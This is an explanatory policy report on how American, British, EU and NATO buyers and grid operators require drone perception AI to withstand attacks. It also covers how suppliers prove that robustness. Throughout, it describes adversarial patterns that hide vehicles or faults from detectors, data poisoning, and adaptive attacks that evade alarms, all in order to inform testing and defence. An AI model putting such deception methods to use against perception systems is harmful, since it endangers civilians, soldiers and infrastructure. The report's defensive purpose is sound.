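Adding deception to the contests, whose next main round is due in spring 2027, would be fairly easy. Painted panels and dummy vehicles need no radio permission, whereas realistic jamming needs permission from aviation and radio regulators, which the programme's test lead, Lieutenant Colonel Leo Burkardt, has found slow to arrange. A red team could inspect each finalist's detector, prepare patterns for it and place them among the ordinary targets. Hegseth's memorandum already requires services that develop drones to set up red teams to work out how to defeat those drones.

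### Whether expendable drones need less assurance

Hegseth argues for lighter rules because small drones "resemble munitions more than high-end airplanes". The Department of Defense memorandum classes them as consumable and exempts most drones of up to 55 pounds from airworthiness requirements. Gauntlet 2 limited the price to $5,500 for a long-range drone and $4,500 for a short-range one. If a drone fails, the unit can launch another. Burkardt adds that requirements change about every 45 days, so a drone that goes through a slow approval could be well tested but already out of date. He would rather have "the 60 percent solution" and fix the rest later.

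This reasoning works well for faults that affect drones independently, such as a bad motor. Suppose that each drone has a 30% chance of failing for such reasons. The chance that four in a row fail is 0.3⁴, or less than 1%. But suppose also that one target in ten carries a pattern that defeats the detector in every drone of that model. If p is the chance of an independent failure, q the share of targets with the pattern and n the number of drones sent, the chance that all of them fail is:

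$$P = q + (1-q)\,p^{\,n}$$

With four drones, the result is 10.7%. With ten it is still 10%, because extra drones do nothing against a weakness they all share.

Unmanned systems have already suffered heavy losses from a shared weakness in navigation. JATEC (2026), a NATO analysis and training centre, writes that their near-total reliance on satellite navigation has led to "unacceptably high attrition rates" once they cross the front line. No comparable public evidence exists for deceptive patterns, so it would be wrong to assume equally large losses from them.

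Buying from several companies reduces the danger, though Neros and Perennial alone account for more than a third of the roughly 60,000 drones. Different companies may build on the same public models, and an attack that works on one company's drones can work on another's.

The expendability argument is weakest when the software picks out the wrong object. The army can accept losing a drone, but a deceived drone might hit a civilian car or a friendly vehicle. The department planned for 40% of the Gauntlet 2 drones to arrive with live munitions.

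Large orders also lower the cost of testing per drone. If a thorough test of Neros's perception software against attacks cost $500,000, an invented but plausible figure, it would add about $36 to the cost of each of the 14,000 drones, less than 1% of the price limit. The department could therefore keep its airframe rules light and still have specialists attack each perception model before a large order. After major retraining, a model would need a shorter version of the test, and a unit that needs an urgent update could install it first and test it afterwards.

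## What British, European and NATO defence buyers require

In Britain, the Ministry of Defence's directive *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (JSP 936, 2024) covers nearly all the AI that the armed forces develop or buy, from personnel software to the detector on an unarmed scouting drone. It requires project teams to analyse how an opponent could mislead the software, but does not specify which attacks to try or how many the software must withstand. The EU's defence agency and NATO have so far offered buyers mostly guidance and plans.

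### Whom the British directive binds

In JSP 936, "must" marks a compulsory step and "should" a recommended one. Both apply to ministry staff, and suppliers take on duties only when a project team writes them into a contract, much as in the United States. Because supporting tools were still in development, the cover note describes the document as, in many ways, "the aiming point or ideal end state". Teams that fall short have to understand the risk and plan how to comply. They can adapt requirements that a particular system cannot meet if they assess the added risk.

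Only Part 1 of the directive has been published. In 2024 the ministry was circulating early guidance for Part 2 internally, so staff may have more specific advice on attacks than the public does. A review of Part 1 was due by November 2026, but it is unclear whether the ministry has changed anything.

The British directive covers more kinds of AI than the American rules. The ministry's examples include object detection for surveillance and reconnaissance, reinforcement learning in autonomous systems, and large language models. The Pentagon's Manual 5000.101 leaves out reinforcement learning and large language models, and its Directive 3000.09 applies its testing rules only to armed systems. In Britain, an unarmed drone that sends its pictures to a vision-language model comes under the same directive as an armed one, though the amount of evidence required depends on the risk.

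### Who answers for a deceived drone

Each major organisation in the ministry must appoint a Responsible AI Senior Officer. The UK Defence Journal reported that all of them had done so by the time of a 2025 progress report. Every AI project must identify its organisation's officer, and the owners of medium- and high-risk projects must notify that officer. When a system moves from development into use, the officer on the receiving side must understand and accept the risk. Each organisation's board sends an annual statement of ethical assurance, backed by auditable evidence, to the second permanent under-secretary, one of the ministry's top civil servants.

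For perception attacks, the most useful duty is to tell the risk owner about every known vulnerability that remains in the design. If testers find a pattern that hides trucks from a drone, a named person has to decide what to do about it. Because the duty covers only known vulnerabilities, a team that never tests any patterns has none to report.

The project team also rates the system's ethical risk by impact and likelihood, and the rating determines who has to approve it:

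| Rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | Second permanent under-secretary, or ministers in exceptional cases |
| Major | A body for the whole of defence, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project |

A cheap drone can therefore be referred to ministers even though its price alone would never require it. However, the team rates the risk that would remain if the safeguards worked as intended, which is an optimistic assumption for perception attacks. In the umbrella experiments, for example, an alarm that caught most ordinary attacks missed nearly all of those designed to avoid it. A team that assumed such an alarm worked could give the drone too low a risk rating and approve it locally.

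### Robustness and security in JSP 936

The ministry defines robustness as the ability to handle inputs outside the intended design and respond appropriately. It treats protection against adversaries separately, as part of security. Security analyses must cover data poisoning and cases where an adversary induces "an incorrect output due to a misleading input". This clearly includes a pattern on a truck's roof, so a British team does not face the doubt about what "tampering" covers in Section 1513 of the American defence act.

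However, a team can do an analysis without testing anything. The testing rules centre on the operational design domain, the conditions in which the designers intend the AI to work. Testers must show that the AI works throughout this domain, including at its boundaries and in realistic edge cases, and that it behaves safely outside the domain.

It is debatable whether a truck with a hostile pattern on its roof belongs inside a domain that the team has defined as "vehicles on open ground in daylight". If it does, the team could treat it as an edge case and test it. If it doesn't, the drone has to respond safely, but it can't respond to a truck that its detector has missed. A buyer can avoid the problem by naming patterned vehicles in the domain definition.

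The ministry also requires performance targets, and the team must show, with confidence that matches the risk of failure, that the system meets them. The ministry gives no figures. Where AI replaces a person or an older system, the team may instead be able to argue that the new system is at least as good overall.

That comparison can conceal a new weakness. Suppose an analyst watching drone video misses five trucks in a hundred and a detector misses three. If an opponent then marks one truck in ten with a pattern that always defeats the detector but doesn't affect the analyst, the detector misses about 13 in a hundred while the analyst still misses five. A fair comparison therefore has to include an opponent who adapts to the new system.

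When the ministry buys a civilian robot, the team must identify how military conditions, particularly hostile acts, differ from those its makers designed it for, and test how far performance drops. The team must also account for any difference between the computer used in testing and the one on the finished vehicle. After an update, it must test both old and new behaviour, which should reveal whether a detector retrained to resist one pattern has become worse at finding ordinary trucks.

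### What a supplier must hand over

JSP 936 is firmer about documents than about the model itself:

| Item | Status |
|---|---|
| Evidence that the supplier has competent people, processes and experience | Compulsory |
| Reasons to trust any third-party or open-source components | Compulsory |
| Origin of all training and test data | Compulsory |
| Information others need to use the model with an understanding of the risks | Compulsory; should include known errors and weaknesses |
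| Access to the data, algorithms and finished models | Recommended as a contract term |
| Clear ownership of intellectual property | Recommended as a contract term |

Access to the model, which a red team needs, is only a recommendation, and the ministry's standard contract terms don't guarantee it either. CSIS's *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026) says those terms were written for patents, designs and technical documents, and don't cover training data or model weights. A British project team that signs the contract before asking for the weights can therefore have the same trouble as an American one.

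The rule on data origins is explicitly meant to keep out vulnerabilities that an adversary has planted. It covers data from the ministry and third parties as well as the supplier's own. Like the Pentagon's data cards, the records it requires could help testers trace poisoned images to a subcontractor. They would help less against staged scenes, because they would correctly show that the images came from a real flight.

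In 2026 the ministry's Defence AI Centre issued a handbook with templates for this paperwork. Whittaker's *AI and Defence* describes cards for the model, the data and the complete system, which teams update as the system changes. The system card should be useful for assessing perception attacks, because the same weakness in a detector may be harmless in one vehicle and dangerous in another. Suppliers do not have to appoint their own senior AI officer.

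Ministry staff still have to judge the documents. CSIS cites a 2025 parliamentary inquiry that found AI expertise had little influence on purchasing decisions. PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* reports that Cockburn and Farrow's 2026 review of JSP 936 identified eight areas of difficulty in applying it, including the adequacy of evidence. A well-completed card with no attack results could probably satisfy an inexperienced buyer.

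### The Model Arena

The Defence AI Centre worked with Advai, a British AI company, and a government investment fund for national security to develop the AI Model Arena, a platform for comparing suppliers' models. The Ministry of Defence's *Launching the AI Model Arena* lists performance, reliability, robustness and security as the four categories of assessment. The Arena opened in March 2026, according to Hogan Lovells' *AI in defence*.

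Advai works with the customer to design tests for each use, such as object detection. Suppliers then submit trained models through a common interface, and the same tests are run on every model. *The AI Model Arena* (Fawcett, 2025), an account from Advai, defines reliability as consistent behaviour in normal conditions, robustness as the same in edge conditions, and security as the same in adversarial ones. The Arena therefore scores natural changes and attacks separately, as the Pentagon's JATIC tools do.

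Fawcett does not explain what "identical" means in the adversarial tests, and the meaning makes a large difference. If testers use the same hostile pictures on every detector, the test favours models that differ from the one the pictures were made to fool. As with the Pentagon's withheld pictures, a detector could do well only because nobody had designed a pattern for it. A fairer test would give testers the same time and access for each model and let them design a new attack for each one. They would need the model's weights, or at least permission to query it many times.

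The ministry also promises suppliers feedback so that they can improve their models. This is useful during development, but if suppliers can resubmit a model, the Arena will need new attacks for each round, just as American testers need new pictures after their own rounds.

Arena results do count in procurement, at least for choosing suppliers to work with. The ministry first presented the Arena as a way to identify promising models for fuller testing before deployment. In September 2026 it used the Arena for a competition to supply computer vision for a swarm of autonomous drones over land. The Ministry of Defence's *UK4 Notice* sets out three stages. The first, from 16 September to 11 October, tested how well models detected military objects. In the second, which ended on 30 October, the remaining suppliers were to work with military users on more realistic data. Those selected for the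 third are due to develop their models further from early 2027. Stotles' *UK4 Notice*, a copy on a tender-tracking site, lists the value as £2.5 million.

The description in the notice requires "strong model performance" but does not mention robustness or security. Attack results may have affected who advanced, but a supplier could not have known that from the description. A good result is not a certificate or permission to fly, and it applies to a model rather than a drone with its own camera, tracker and flight controls.

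CSIS describes the Arena as a pilot that has not been made permanent. It found no defined process for using the results in checks on systems already in service, and recommends creating one. The need has grown since April 2026, when the ministry opened a three-month purchasing route for software, AI and off-the-shelf equipment. Buyers using that route may have little evidence about attacks beyond the Arena's results.

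### European guidance and national test centres

The European Defence Agency, which helps EU countries develop military capabilities together, published the risk guideline *Trustworthiness for AI in Defence (TAID)* in 2025. It covers evasion, poisoning and what it calls oracle attacks, in which someone queries a model to copy it or to extract information about it or its training data. For each type of attack, it describes the damage and suggests what to measure and how to reduce the risk. It sets no pass marks and creates no duties for suppliers.

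The agency recommends defending against evasion attacks by monitoring the model in use, training it on correctly labelled examples of manipulated data and specifying a threat model, which is the most useful of these steps for a buyer. It acknowledges that no single defence works against every attack and that some defences reduce performance under normal conditions. A contract should therefore also set a minimum performance for those conditions, because a supplier could otherwise meet the attack requirement with a detector that misses more unmarked trucks.

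The guideline is weaker on how to recognise and measure evasion. It describes evasion as small changes that look normal to a person, which fits early laboratory attacks but not a conspicuous patch or a sign with a false instruction. It suggests measuring explainability and reliability for evasion, but lists robustness as a measure for oracle attacks. A buyer who followed it literally might never measure how often evasion attacks succeed.

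The European Defence Agency's separate page, *Test, Validation, and Verification*, covers autonomous systems but not adversarial attacks. The agency accepts, as the Pentagon does in its guidebook, that testers can no longer cover every scenario. It also says that the lack of common certification standards makes it hard to get approval in several countries. National test centres meet through a network called the Defence Test and Evaluation Base, and the agency writes that they "could" coordinate their work so that one centre's certification of similar equipment would count elsewhere.

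For now, a company that sells the same drone to three European armies may have to put it through three sets of tests. Attack tests would be particularly hard to share, because success rates are comparable only if the test centres assume the same attacker. The centres would also have to exchange details of attack patterns that work, and a government might not want to reveal how to blind its own drones.

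### Where the EU's AI Act stops

The AI Act does not fill this gap. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems that people market or use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, since the EU's treaties leave national security to member states. An army's demands on its own drones therefore come from national rules and contracts. Dual-use products are different, as Mahmud, in *The Assurance Gap*, points out, because the exclusion depends on the word "exclusively". The Act's preamble explains how to treat mixed cases, which for drones would work out roughly as follows:

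| Case | Does the AI Act apply? |
|---|---|
| A company sells a drone only to armed forces | No |
| A company sells the same drone to an army and a port authority | Yes, to the product; the army's own use stays outside |
| An army lends its drone to the police for crowd monitoring | Yes, for that use; the police have to make sure it complies |
| An army buys a civilian drone off the shelf | Not to the army's use |

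Even where the Act applies, its robustness duties cover only uses classed as high-risk, so a civilian drone does not automatically have to meet them. An army that buys a dual-use drone may inherit useful civilian documents, but the supplier probably prepared them with an intruder in mind rather than an enemy who can study captured drones in a laboratory, so the army still has to write its own requirement for resisting attacks.

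### NATO's unfinished standard

NATO's principles for the responsible use of AI include reliability, and its Data and Artificial Intelligence Review Board has been developing a certification standard. According to Mahmud, work began in February 2023 and was planned to finish at the end of that year. In JSP 936, the Ministry of Defence described the standard as still in development in November 2024. It is unclear whether the board has finished since, or whether the standard will include attack tests. Suppliers should not promise a NATO certificate for their perception software until they know that one exists and what it covers.

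A certificate might not be enough for a British buyer. Under JSP 936, the responsible officer must be satisfied that foreign AI meets British policy, and the purchase must come with a statement of ethical assurance. An ally's certificate could supply some of the evidence, but the directive does not provide for accepting it automatically. The Ministry of Defence expects NATO's work to influence later versions of its own rules.

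National standards could go further than NATO's. Britain's Defence Standard 00-055 covers software safety in defence systems, including machine learning but not other kinds of AI. The Ministry of Defence requires compliance where appropriate. As a safety standard, it complements attack testing but does not replace it. No well-known European scheme publishes both a set of attacks on military perception systems and the scores a product needs to pass.

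### Comparison with the American rules

The American and British rules differ less in whom they bind than in what they require of testers:

| Document | Whom it binds | Attack tests | Numerical threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09 | Defense Department, for armed systems | Required against adaptive adversaries, but no list of attacks | None |
| US Manual 5000.101 | Defense Department | Evasion, poisoning and others, in live-fire testing | None |
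| JSP 936 | Ministry of Defence | None by name; analysis of misleading inputs and poisoning is compulsory | None |
| Model Arena | Suppliers that enter | "Adversarial conditions", without published details | None published |
| European Defence Agency guideline | Nobody | Describes three families of attack, without a set test | None |
| NATO certification standard | Nobody yet | Unknown | Unknown |

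The American manual is stronger on testing, because a team that runs live-fire tests cannot substitute a written analysis for the attacks. The British directive, JSP 936, is stronger when a programme skips live-fire testing, because it requires analysis of attacks for any system in scope. JSP 936 does not prevent a British team from copying the manual's list of attacks into its test plan.

Neither country supplies a number, so the buyer has to choose one. Reversing the calculation for Shrestha and colleagues' printed patches at least turns the ministry's rule, that confidence should match the risk, into a number of trials. To conclude with confidence C that an attack's true success rate is below p, the buyer needs n independent trials without a successful attack, where

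$$n \ge \frac{\ln(1-C)}{\ln(1-p)}$$

Showing with 95% confidence that attacks succeed less than 10% of the time takes 29 trials without a successful attack. Showing a rate below 5% takes 59, and below 1% takes 299. A team might accept 29 for a drone that inspects its own side's fences and insist on 299 for one that reports targets to a gun crew. Thirty passes over the same truck on the same afternoon are not independent trials, so the team would have to vary the pattern, place and light. The requirement should also state whether the attackers had a copy of the model.

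## What critical-infrastructure operators require

Armed forces write most of the rules for their own drones, but a company that runs a power grid has to satisfy aviation, product and security authorities before it flies one. It also has to set its own requirements for anything those authorities don't cover.

Suppose a grid operator wants drones to inspect 5,000 kilometres of high-voltage line. The drones take off from boxes at substations, and the pilot sits in a distant control room. AI perception does two jobs on these drones. Flight perception keeps the aircraft clear of wires, towers and other traffic and finds it a place to land. Inspection perception searches the pictures for cracked insulators, worn fittings and trees growing too close to the line. An attack on flight perception could bring a drone down on a road, and one on inspection perception could leave a dangerous fault on a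 tower undetected.

A fault missed by a drone inspection can do far more harm than a drone crash. In 2018 a worn hook on a Californian transmission tower broke and started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. Nobody had deceived an inspector, but the fire shows how much harm the failure of one small part can cause. Aviation authorities, however, focus on the flight and leave the inspection to others.

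### Permission to fly in the United States

Under Part 107 of the Federal Aviation Administration's rules, most commercial drones need an individual waiver to fly beyond the pilot's visual line of sight, as CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains. The applicant must show that the flights will be safe, but Part 107 has no standard for machine-learning software.

The FAA wants to replace most of these waivers with Part 108, a new set of rules for routine flights at or below 400 feet. Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations* lists aircraft standards, separation from other traffic, operator authorisation and cybersecurity among the subjects the rules would cover. Manufacturers would declare that their aircraft meet industry standards accepted by the FAA, so they would have to address deceptive patterns only if one of those standards covered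 them.

The FAA published the proposal in August 2025 and sent the final rule to the White House for review on 10 July 2026. *Part 108 final rule sent to OIRA for review* (Harrison, 2026) reported that the rule's contents were not yet public. *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* (Ryan, 2026) reported that the review was still under way on 3 December, four days before Congress's deadline. Until the rule takes effect, the grid operator needs waivers.

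The proposed right-of-way rules would affect how much a drone depends on its cameras. Crewed aircraft that don't broadcast their position would have to give way to drones in some circumstances, but not when they are using an airport, flying in the controlled airspace around busy airports or flying over the most densely populated areas. Along a rural line, a drone could therefore rely largely on radio broadcasts to avoid traffic, although an attacker can fake those too. Where the exceptions apply, the drone would need another way to detect aircraft that aren't broadcasting. If it used a learned camera detector, an attacker who deceived the detector could cause a collision. Ryan adds that the Government Accountability Office found gaps in the FAA's planning for collision avoidance between crewed aircraft and drones.

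The FAA has a plan for AI but no binding rules. Its 2024 roadmap for AI safety assurance distinguishes learned AI, which stays fixed after training, from learning AI, which keeps changing in service. The agency intends to begin with low-risk uses, proceed in small steps and draw on industry standards. A drone with a fixed detector fits this approach well. If the supplier retrains the detector every month on the operator's images, each version is a new learned model, and the operator should decide in advance how much testing to repeat.

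### Permission to fly in the EU

EU drone rules range from an "open" category that needs no prior permission to a "certified" category for the riskiest flights. Inspections beyond the pilot's sight usually fall between them, in the "specific" category, where the operator normally needs an authorisation based on a risk assessment. The standard method considers the danger to people on the ground and to other aircraft and assigns the operation a level from SAIL I to SAIL VI. (SAIL stands for specific assurance and integrity level.)

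The level determines who checks the design. At SAIL III, designers can declare that they meet the relevant safety objectives, using methods set out in *Means of compliance (MoC) for the design of UAS* from EASA, the EU's aviation safety agency. At SAIL IV, EASA verifies the design, and higher levels require certification. The assessment concentrates on how the operator could lose control of the drone and who might be underneath, so a drone that flies perfectly could pass even if it overlooks every worn hook.

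EASA's rules on AI are still proposals. In November 2025 it published detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation (NPA 2025-07), in response to the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. Unmanned Airspace reported that a second proposal would add these specifications to the rules for each branch of aviation during 2026. EASA's terms of reference for this work, *Artificial intelligence trustworthiness*, list the two main drone regulations for amendment. But EASA (2026) did not mention a second proposal when it described its progress to Asian and Pacific regulators in September.

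EASA's guidance, published as a series of concept papers, classifies AI by the role it leaves to people. Software that marks suspect insulators for a human inspector would probably be Level 1, which covers assistance. A drone that flies its route with little or no human intervention would be Level 3. The current issue, from March 2024, covers only Levels 1 and 2. In June 2026, EASA began consulting on a new issue that adds Level 3 and reinforcement learning.

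EASA suggests that authorities ask applicants for evidence from normal, abnormal and edge-case conditions, and ask how they will detect cyber threats and misuse in service. A supplier could answer with tests in fog and glare and a description of its encryption, so an authority worried about deceptive patterns has to ask about them directly.

### What Article 15 of the AI Act demands

Article 15 of the EU AI Act is probably the clearest legal requirement on either side of the Atlantic for civilian AI to resist attacks on its inputs, but it applies only to high-risk systems, which must have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity throughout their lives. Separate paragraphs cover robustness, meaning resilience to errors, faults and inconsistencies in the system or its surroundings, and cybersecurity, meaning resilience to outsiders who exploit vulnerabilities to change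 the system's use, outputs or performance.

Cybersecurity requirements cover deceptive patterns. Suppliers must, "where appropriate", take measures to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning, tampering with pre-trained components, theft of confidential information and inputs designed to make a model err. A pattern painted on a tower to hide a fault is clearly an input designed to make a model err.

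*Robustness and Cybersecurity in the EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) explains that machine-learning researchers use "robustness" more broadly than the Act does. The division between the two paragraphs could therefore mislead a buyer, because a supplier's robustness report may cover attacks, or it may satisfy only the first paragraph.

Article 15 sets no maximum attack success rate and does not specify how much to assume the attacker knows. The phrase "where appropriate" also lets a supplier argue that no one would try to deceive a drone that photographs insulators. However, Article 13 requires the supplier to state in the instructions for use the levels of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity it tested, and the foreseeable circumstances that could affect them. An operator can read those instructions before signing the contract.

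A draft European standard on the cybersecurity of high-risk AI, *prEN 18282*, may eventually supply more detail. According to iTeh Standards, the draft names both data poisoning and adversarial examples and provides "objective criteria" for deciding whether a measure achieves its security goal. Because it is still a draft, meeting it does not yet give a supplier any legal presumption of compliance.

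### When an inspection drone counts as high-risk

The AI Act covers AI systems intended as safety components in the management and operation of certain infrastructure, including the electricity supply. According to *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, a briefing by the law firm McCann FitzGerald on the European Commission's draft guidelines, the operator must also be a designated "critical entity" under a separate EU directive. Member states had until July 2026 to designate these entities. The same software at a smaller, undesignated grid company would be outside this part of the Act.

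Examples in the European Commission's *Critical Infrastructure*, a page of the draft guidelines, show how fine the distinctions are:

| AI system | High-risk in the draft? |
|---|---|
| Drone control system that directly protects a site's perimeter | Yes |
| Software that spots anomalies in grid data to support decisions on load, stability or shutdown | Yes |
| Patrol robot in a heating plant that can only detect problems | No |
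| Software that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline with independent safety systems | No |
| Software that warns a grid control centre of likely outages, as one precaution among several | No |

The draft does not include power-line inspection among its examples, and it supports arguments both for and against classing it as high-risk. The patrol-robot and pipeline-software examples suggest that a drone that only reports faults is not high-risk. But the draft also counts detecting a need for maintenance as a safety function if neglecting that maintenance could directly compromise the infrastructure's physical integrity, as failing to replace a worn hook could.

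Whether the software is high-risk is probably best judged by whether anything else would catch a fault it missed. If inspectors still look at every picture, the software is one precaution among several. If the operator has ended its foot and helicopter patrols and sends crews only where the software reports a fault, the case for calling it high-risk is much stronger.

The supplier's description of a product also affects whether it counts as a safety component, but is not decisive. In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, narrowed the definition of a safety component. A component now has a safety function only if its intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to people or property. A supplier might therefore prefer to advertise cheaper inspections rather than fire prevention. But a component also qualifies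 if its failure endangers people or property, however the supplier describes it. The chapter on regulated products in the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) includes false negatives, such as missed faults, among such failures.

The guidelines will not be binding even when final, and only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation on the draft closed in June 2026, and no final version appears to have been published. Richard Ryan, a barrister who specialises in drones, writes in sUAS News' *The Drone in the Room* (2026) that the Act barely mentions drones and that these worked examples will determine the boundary in practice. He adds that a flight controller with fixed logic arguably isn't an AI system.

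The AI Act leaves the design of unmanned aircraft largely to aviation law, so Article 15 does not apply directly to perception software that counts as high-risk because it keeps the drone in the air. Instead, the EU must take the Act's requirements "into account" when it writes new aviation rules. Article 15 may therefore apply in full to a drone's crack-detection software but only indirectly to the software that keeps it flying. If one model does both jobs, it is hard to say which rules take precedence.

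Ground robots that patrol substations are in a similar position because the Digital Omnibus moved machinery into the same group as aircraft. The Commission must add matching AI requirements to the machinery rules by August 2028.

### Dates, and drones already on the market

The EU AI Act's high-risk rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026. The Digital Omnibus postponed them because standards and national authorities were running late. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as critical infrastructure and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products.

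The effective date for a particular drone may be much later. If a supplier lawfully puts one unit of a system on the market before the rules apply, it can keep selling units of the same type and model without meeting them, as long as the design doesn't change significantly. A grid operator could therefore buy 40 drones in 2029 with inspection software that has never had to meet Article 15, because the supplier sold the first copy in October 2027. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless.

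Retraining makes this exemption harder to apply, because a new detector in an unchanged drone might count as either a significant design change or a routine update. The supplier has a reason to call it routine, and may have a reason not to retrain a vulnerable model at all. An operator can avoid this dispute by requiring Article 15 evidence for every version, regardless of when the system was first sold.

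### Product and sector security rules

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers most products that contain software and connect to a device or network. It will probably cover the inspection drone unless the drone needs aviation certification, which would take it outside the Act. Manufacturers must assess cybersecurity risks, protect data and access, and supply security updates. They have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities since 11 September 2026, and the main requirements apply from 11 December 2027.

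A high-risk AI system that meets the essential requirements of the Cyber Resilience Act is deemed to meet the cybersecurity requirements in Article 15 of the AI Act, but only to the extent that its declaration of conformity covers them. According to the Cyber Resilience Act's preamble, the risk assessment for such a system should consider data poisoning and adversarial attacks. A buyer should therefore ask for the risk assessment as well as the declaration, to check whether it considers adversarial inputs to the camera.

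The NIS2 Directive applies to the grid operator itself. It requires large and medium-sized energy companies, among others, to manage cyber risks, including those from suppliers and the systems they buy. A company must give early warning of a significant incident within 24 hours, and its directors must approve and oversee its security measures. Member states had to put the directive into national law by October 2024, but many were late. An EU network code adds cybersecurity duties for companies that affect cross-border electricity flows.

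NIS2 does not mention attacks on a model's inputs. It defines an incident as an event that compromises the availability, authenticity, integrity or confidentiality of data or services. If someone paints a pattern that hides a fault from the model, the inspection photograph is still authentic and nobody has altered it in transit. The operator could argue that the model's wrong conclusion is compromised data, but it could also overlook its duty to report the attack.

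American grid companies also have mandatory cybersecurity standards, known as NERC CIP, which focus on equipment whose failure or misuse could affect the bulk power system within 15 minutes. A drone that feeds an automatic shutdown system might qualify, but one that sends photographs to a maintenance office seldom will. The origin rules described earlier bind a private utility mainly when federal money pays for its drones.

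The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) fills part of the gap with voluntary advice. Its 2024 guidance with the FBI on Chinese-made drones covers data theft, software updates and access to the operator's network. In December 2025, CISA and foreign partner agencies issued principles for using AI in operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to understand the risks of AI, keep people responsible for safety decisions and plan for the AI to fail. This advice would help a grid operator decide whether a drone's report should ever trigger a shutdown by itself, but it doesn't include a pass/fail test for suppliers.

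This table sorts the demands on the purchase by whether they name attacks on a model's inputs:

| Demand | Names attacks on inputs? | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 15 | Yes, for high-risk systems | Law; applies from 2 December 2027 for infrastructure uses |
| Draft standard prEN 18282 | Yes | Draft |
| Cyber Resilience Act | In its preamble, for high-risk AI; otherwise product security in general | Reporting duties apply; main requirements from 11 December 2027 |
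| EASA's AI specifications | Indirectly, because they respond to the AI Act's requirements | Proposal |
| EU drone authorisation | No; safe flight | In force |
| NIS2 | No; systems, incidents and supply chain | In force through national laws |
| FAA waiver under Part 107 | No; safe flight | In force |
| FAA Part 108 | Text of the final rule not public; proposal covers cybersecurity | Under review on 3 December |
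| FAA roadmap for AI | No set test | Plan |
| NERC CIP | No; control systems and their suppliers | In force |
| CISA's drone guidance | No; data, links and software | Voluntary |
| CISA's principles for AI | No set test | Voluntary |

### What the operator can put in its tender

Nothing in that table requires an American supplier to show that its inspection software withstands deceptive patterns. European suppliers will have to show this from December 2027 at the earliest, but operators can ask for it now. McCann FitzGerald points out that European operators need not tell a supplier whether they are critical entities, because they can require high-risk compliance in the procurement documents. Doing so would also settle the doubt about whether line inspection is high-risk.

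No well-known public tender from a grid operator requires resistance to perception attacks. Private American utilities generally don't have to publish their specifications, and European utilities must advertise larger contracts but can withhold confidential details, so unpublished requirements may exist.

A clause might read: "Testers who have a copy of the detector shall try to hide worn fittings from it with paint, printed patterns and attached objects. The detector shall report the worn fitting in each of 59 independent trials." Passing would show with 95% confidence, by the calculation in the previous section, that similar attacks succeed less than 5% of the time in similar conditions. The tender should also limit false alarms, because a detector that reports every fitting as worn would pass this test but send crews to climb thousands of towers with sound fittings.

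Another clause could require the supplier to keep every picture so that people can check a random sample of those the detector has passed as clear. If inspectors look at a share s of these pictures, and an attacker has hidden k faults that each appear in one picture, the chance of finding at least one is about

$$P = 1 - (1-s)^k$$

With a 5% sample, the inspectors have a 51% chance of catching an attacker who has hidden 14 faults, but only a 5% chance of finding a single hidden fault. Random checks are therefore a reasonable defence against a pattern used all along the line, but a poor one against sabotage of a chosen tower. The operator could have people look at every picture of the towers where a failure would do most harm.

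### What differs from defence

A grid operator's opponents probably have less money than an enemy army, but some have better access. A maintenance contractor could hide unfinished work from the detector, or make it report false faults if the operator pays per repair. His job takes him up the tower, and a strip of tape he left there would be unlikely to raise suspicion. Thieves may want to enter a substation without a patrol drone detecting them. A hostile state might want to disable a line, though it has simpler ways than deceiving an inspection drone. These are plausible threats rather than documented cases.

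Inspection drones are also unusually predictable, because they photograph the same towers from almost the same positions on every round so that the operator can compare the pictures. Battlefield drones are rarely this predictable. In Shrestha and colleagues' simulations with vehicles, attacks tailored to an exact view worked much better than a general-purpose patch, so the operator could make sabotage harder by varying the camera angle.

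An army may accept losing a cheap drone over a battlefield, but a grid operator's drones fly over roads and farms whose owners haven't accepted the risk of a crash. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and treats software as a product. A court may consider safety-related cybersecurity requirements when it decides whether a product was defective, and a third party's contribution to the damage doesn't reduce the manufacturer's liability. If someone paints a pattern that deceives a drone and the drone injures a walker, the walker might therefore have a claim against the manufacturer.

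The directive gives the grid operator much less protection, because only individuals can claim compensation under it and it excludes property used only for business. If a missed fault destroys a transformer, the operator has to rely on its contract with the supplier. If the fault also starts a fire, the operator may have to compensate its neighbours. California's courts have held utilities liable for fires started by their equipment even without negligence, so a utility there could not escape such a claim by showing that someone had deceived its drone.

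EU law requires third-party insurance for drones over 20 kilograms, and many member states also require it for lighter ones. The required insurance must cover sabotage and terrorism. The FAA does not require liability insurance under Part 107, so an American operator has to decide what to insure. An operator with both aviation and cyber insurance could find that neither policy covers a loss caused by a deceptive pattern, if the aviation insurer calls it a cyberattack and the cyber insurer argues that nobody broke into a computer. The operator should ask both insurers, in writing, which of them would pay.

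## How suppliers show that perception withstands attack

A supplier that accepts a clause like the grid operator's has to let testers attack its detector 59 times and report the results. It can also offer mathematical guarantees about the model, or show that other sensors and software will limit the harm when the model is wrong. Much of the research behind this evidence concerns still images rather than vehicles. Of the 237 papers that Lopez Pellicer and colleagues reviewed, 115 deal with defences, and only 33 of those are specific to autonomous systems.

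### Attack tests

A sound attack test starts with a written threat model. Testers measure the model's performance without an attack, then attack it with its defence switched off, and finally with the defence on. In the last step, called adaptive attack testing, they should use everything they know about the defence to design new attacks against the complete system. If they only reuse the patterns they made for the undefended model, they learn only how well the defence works against an attacker who doesn't know about it.

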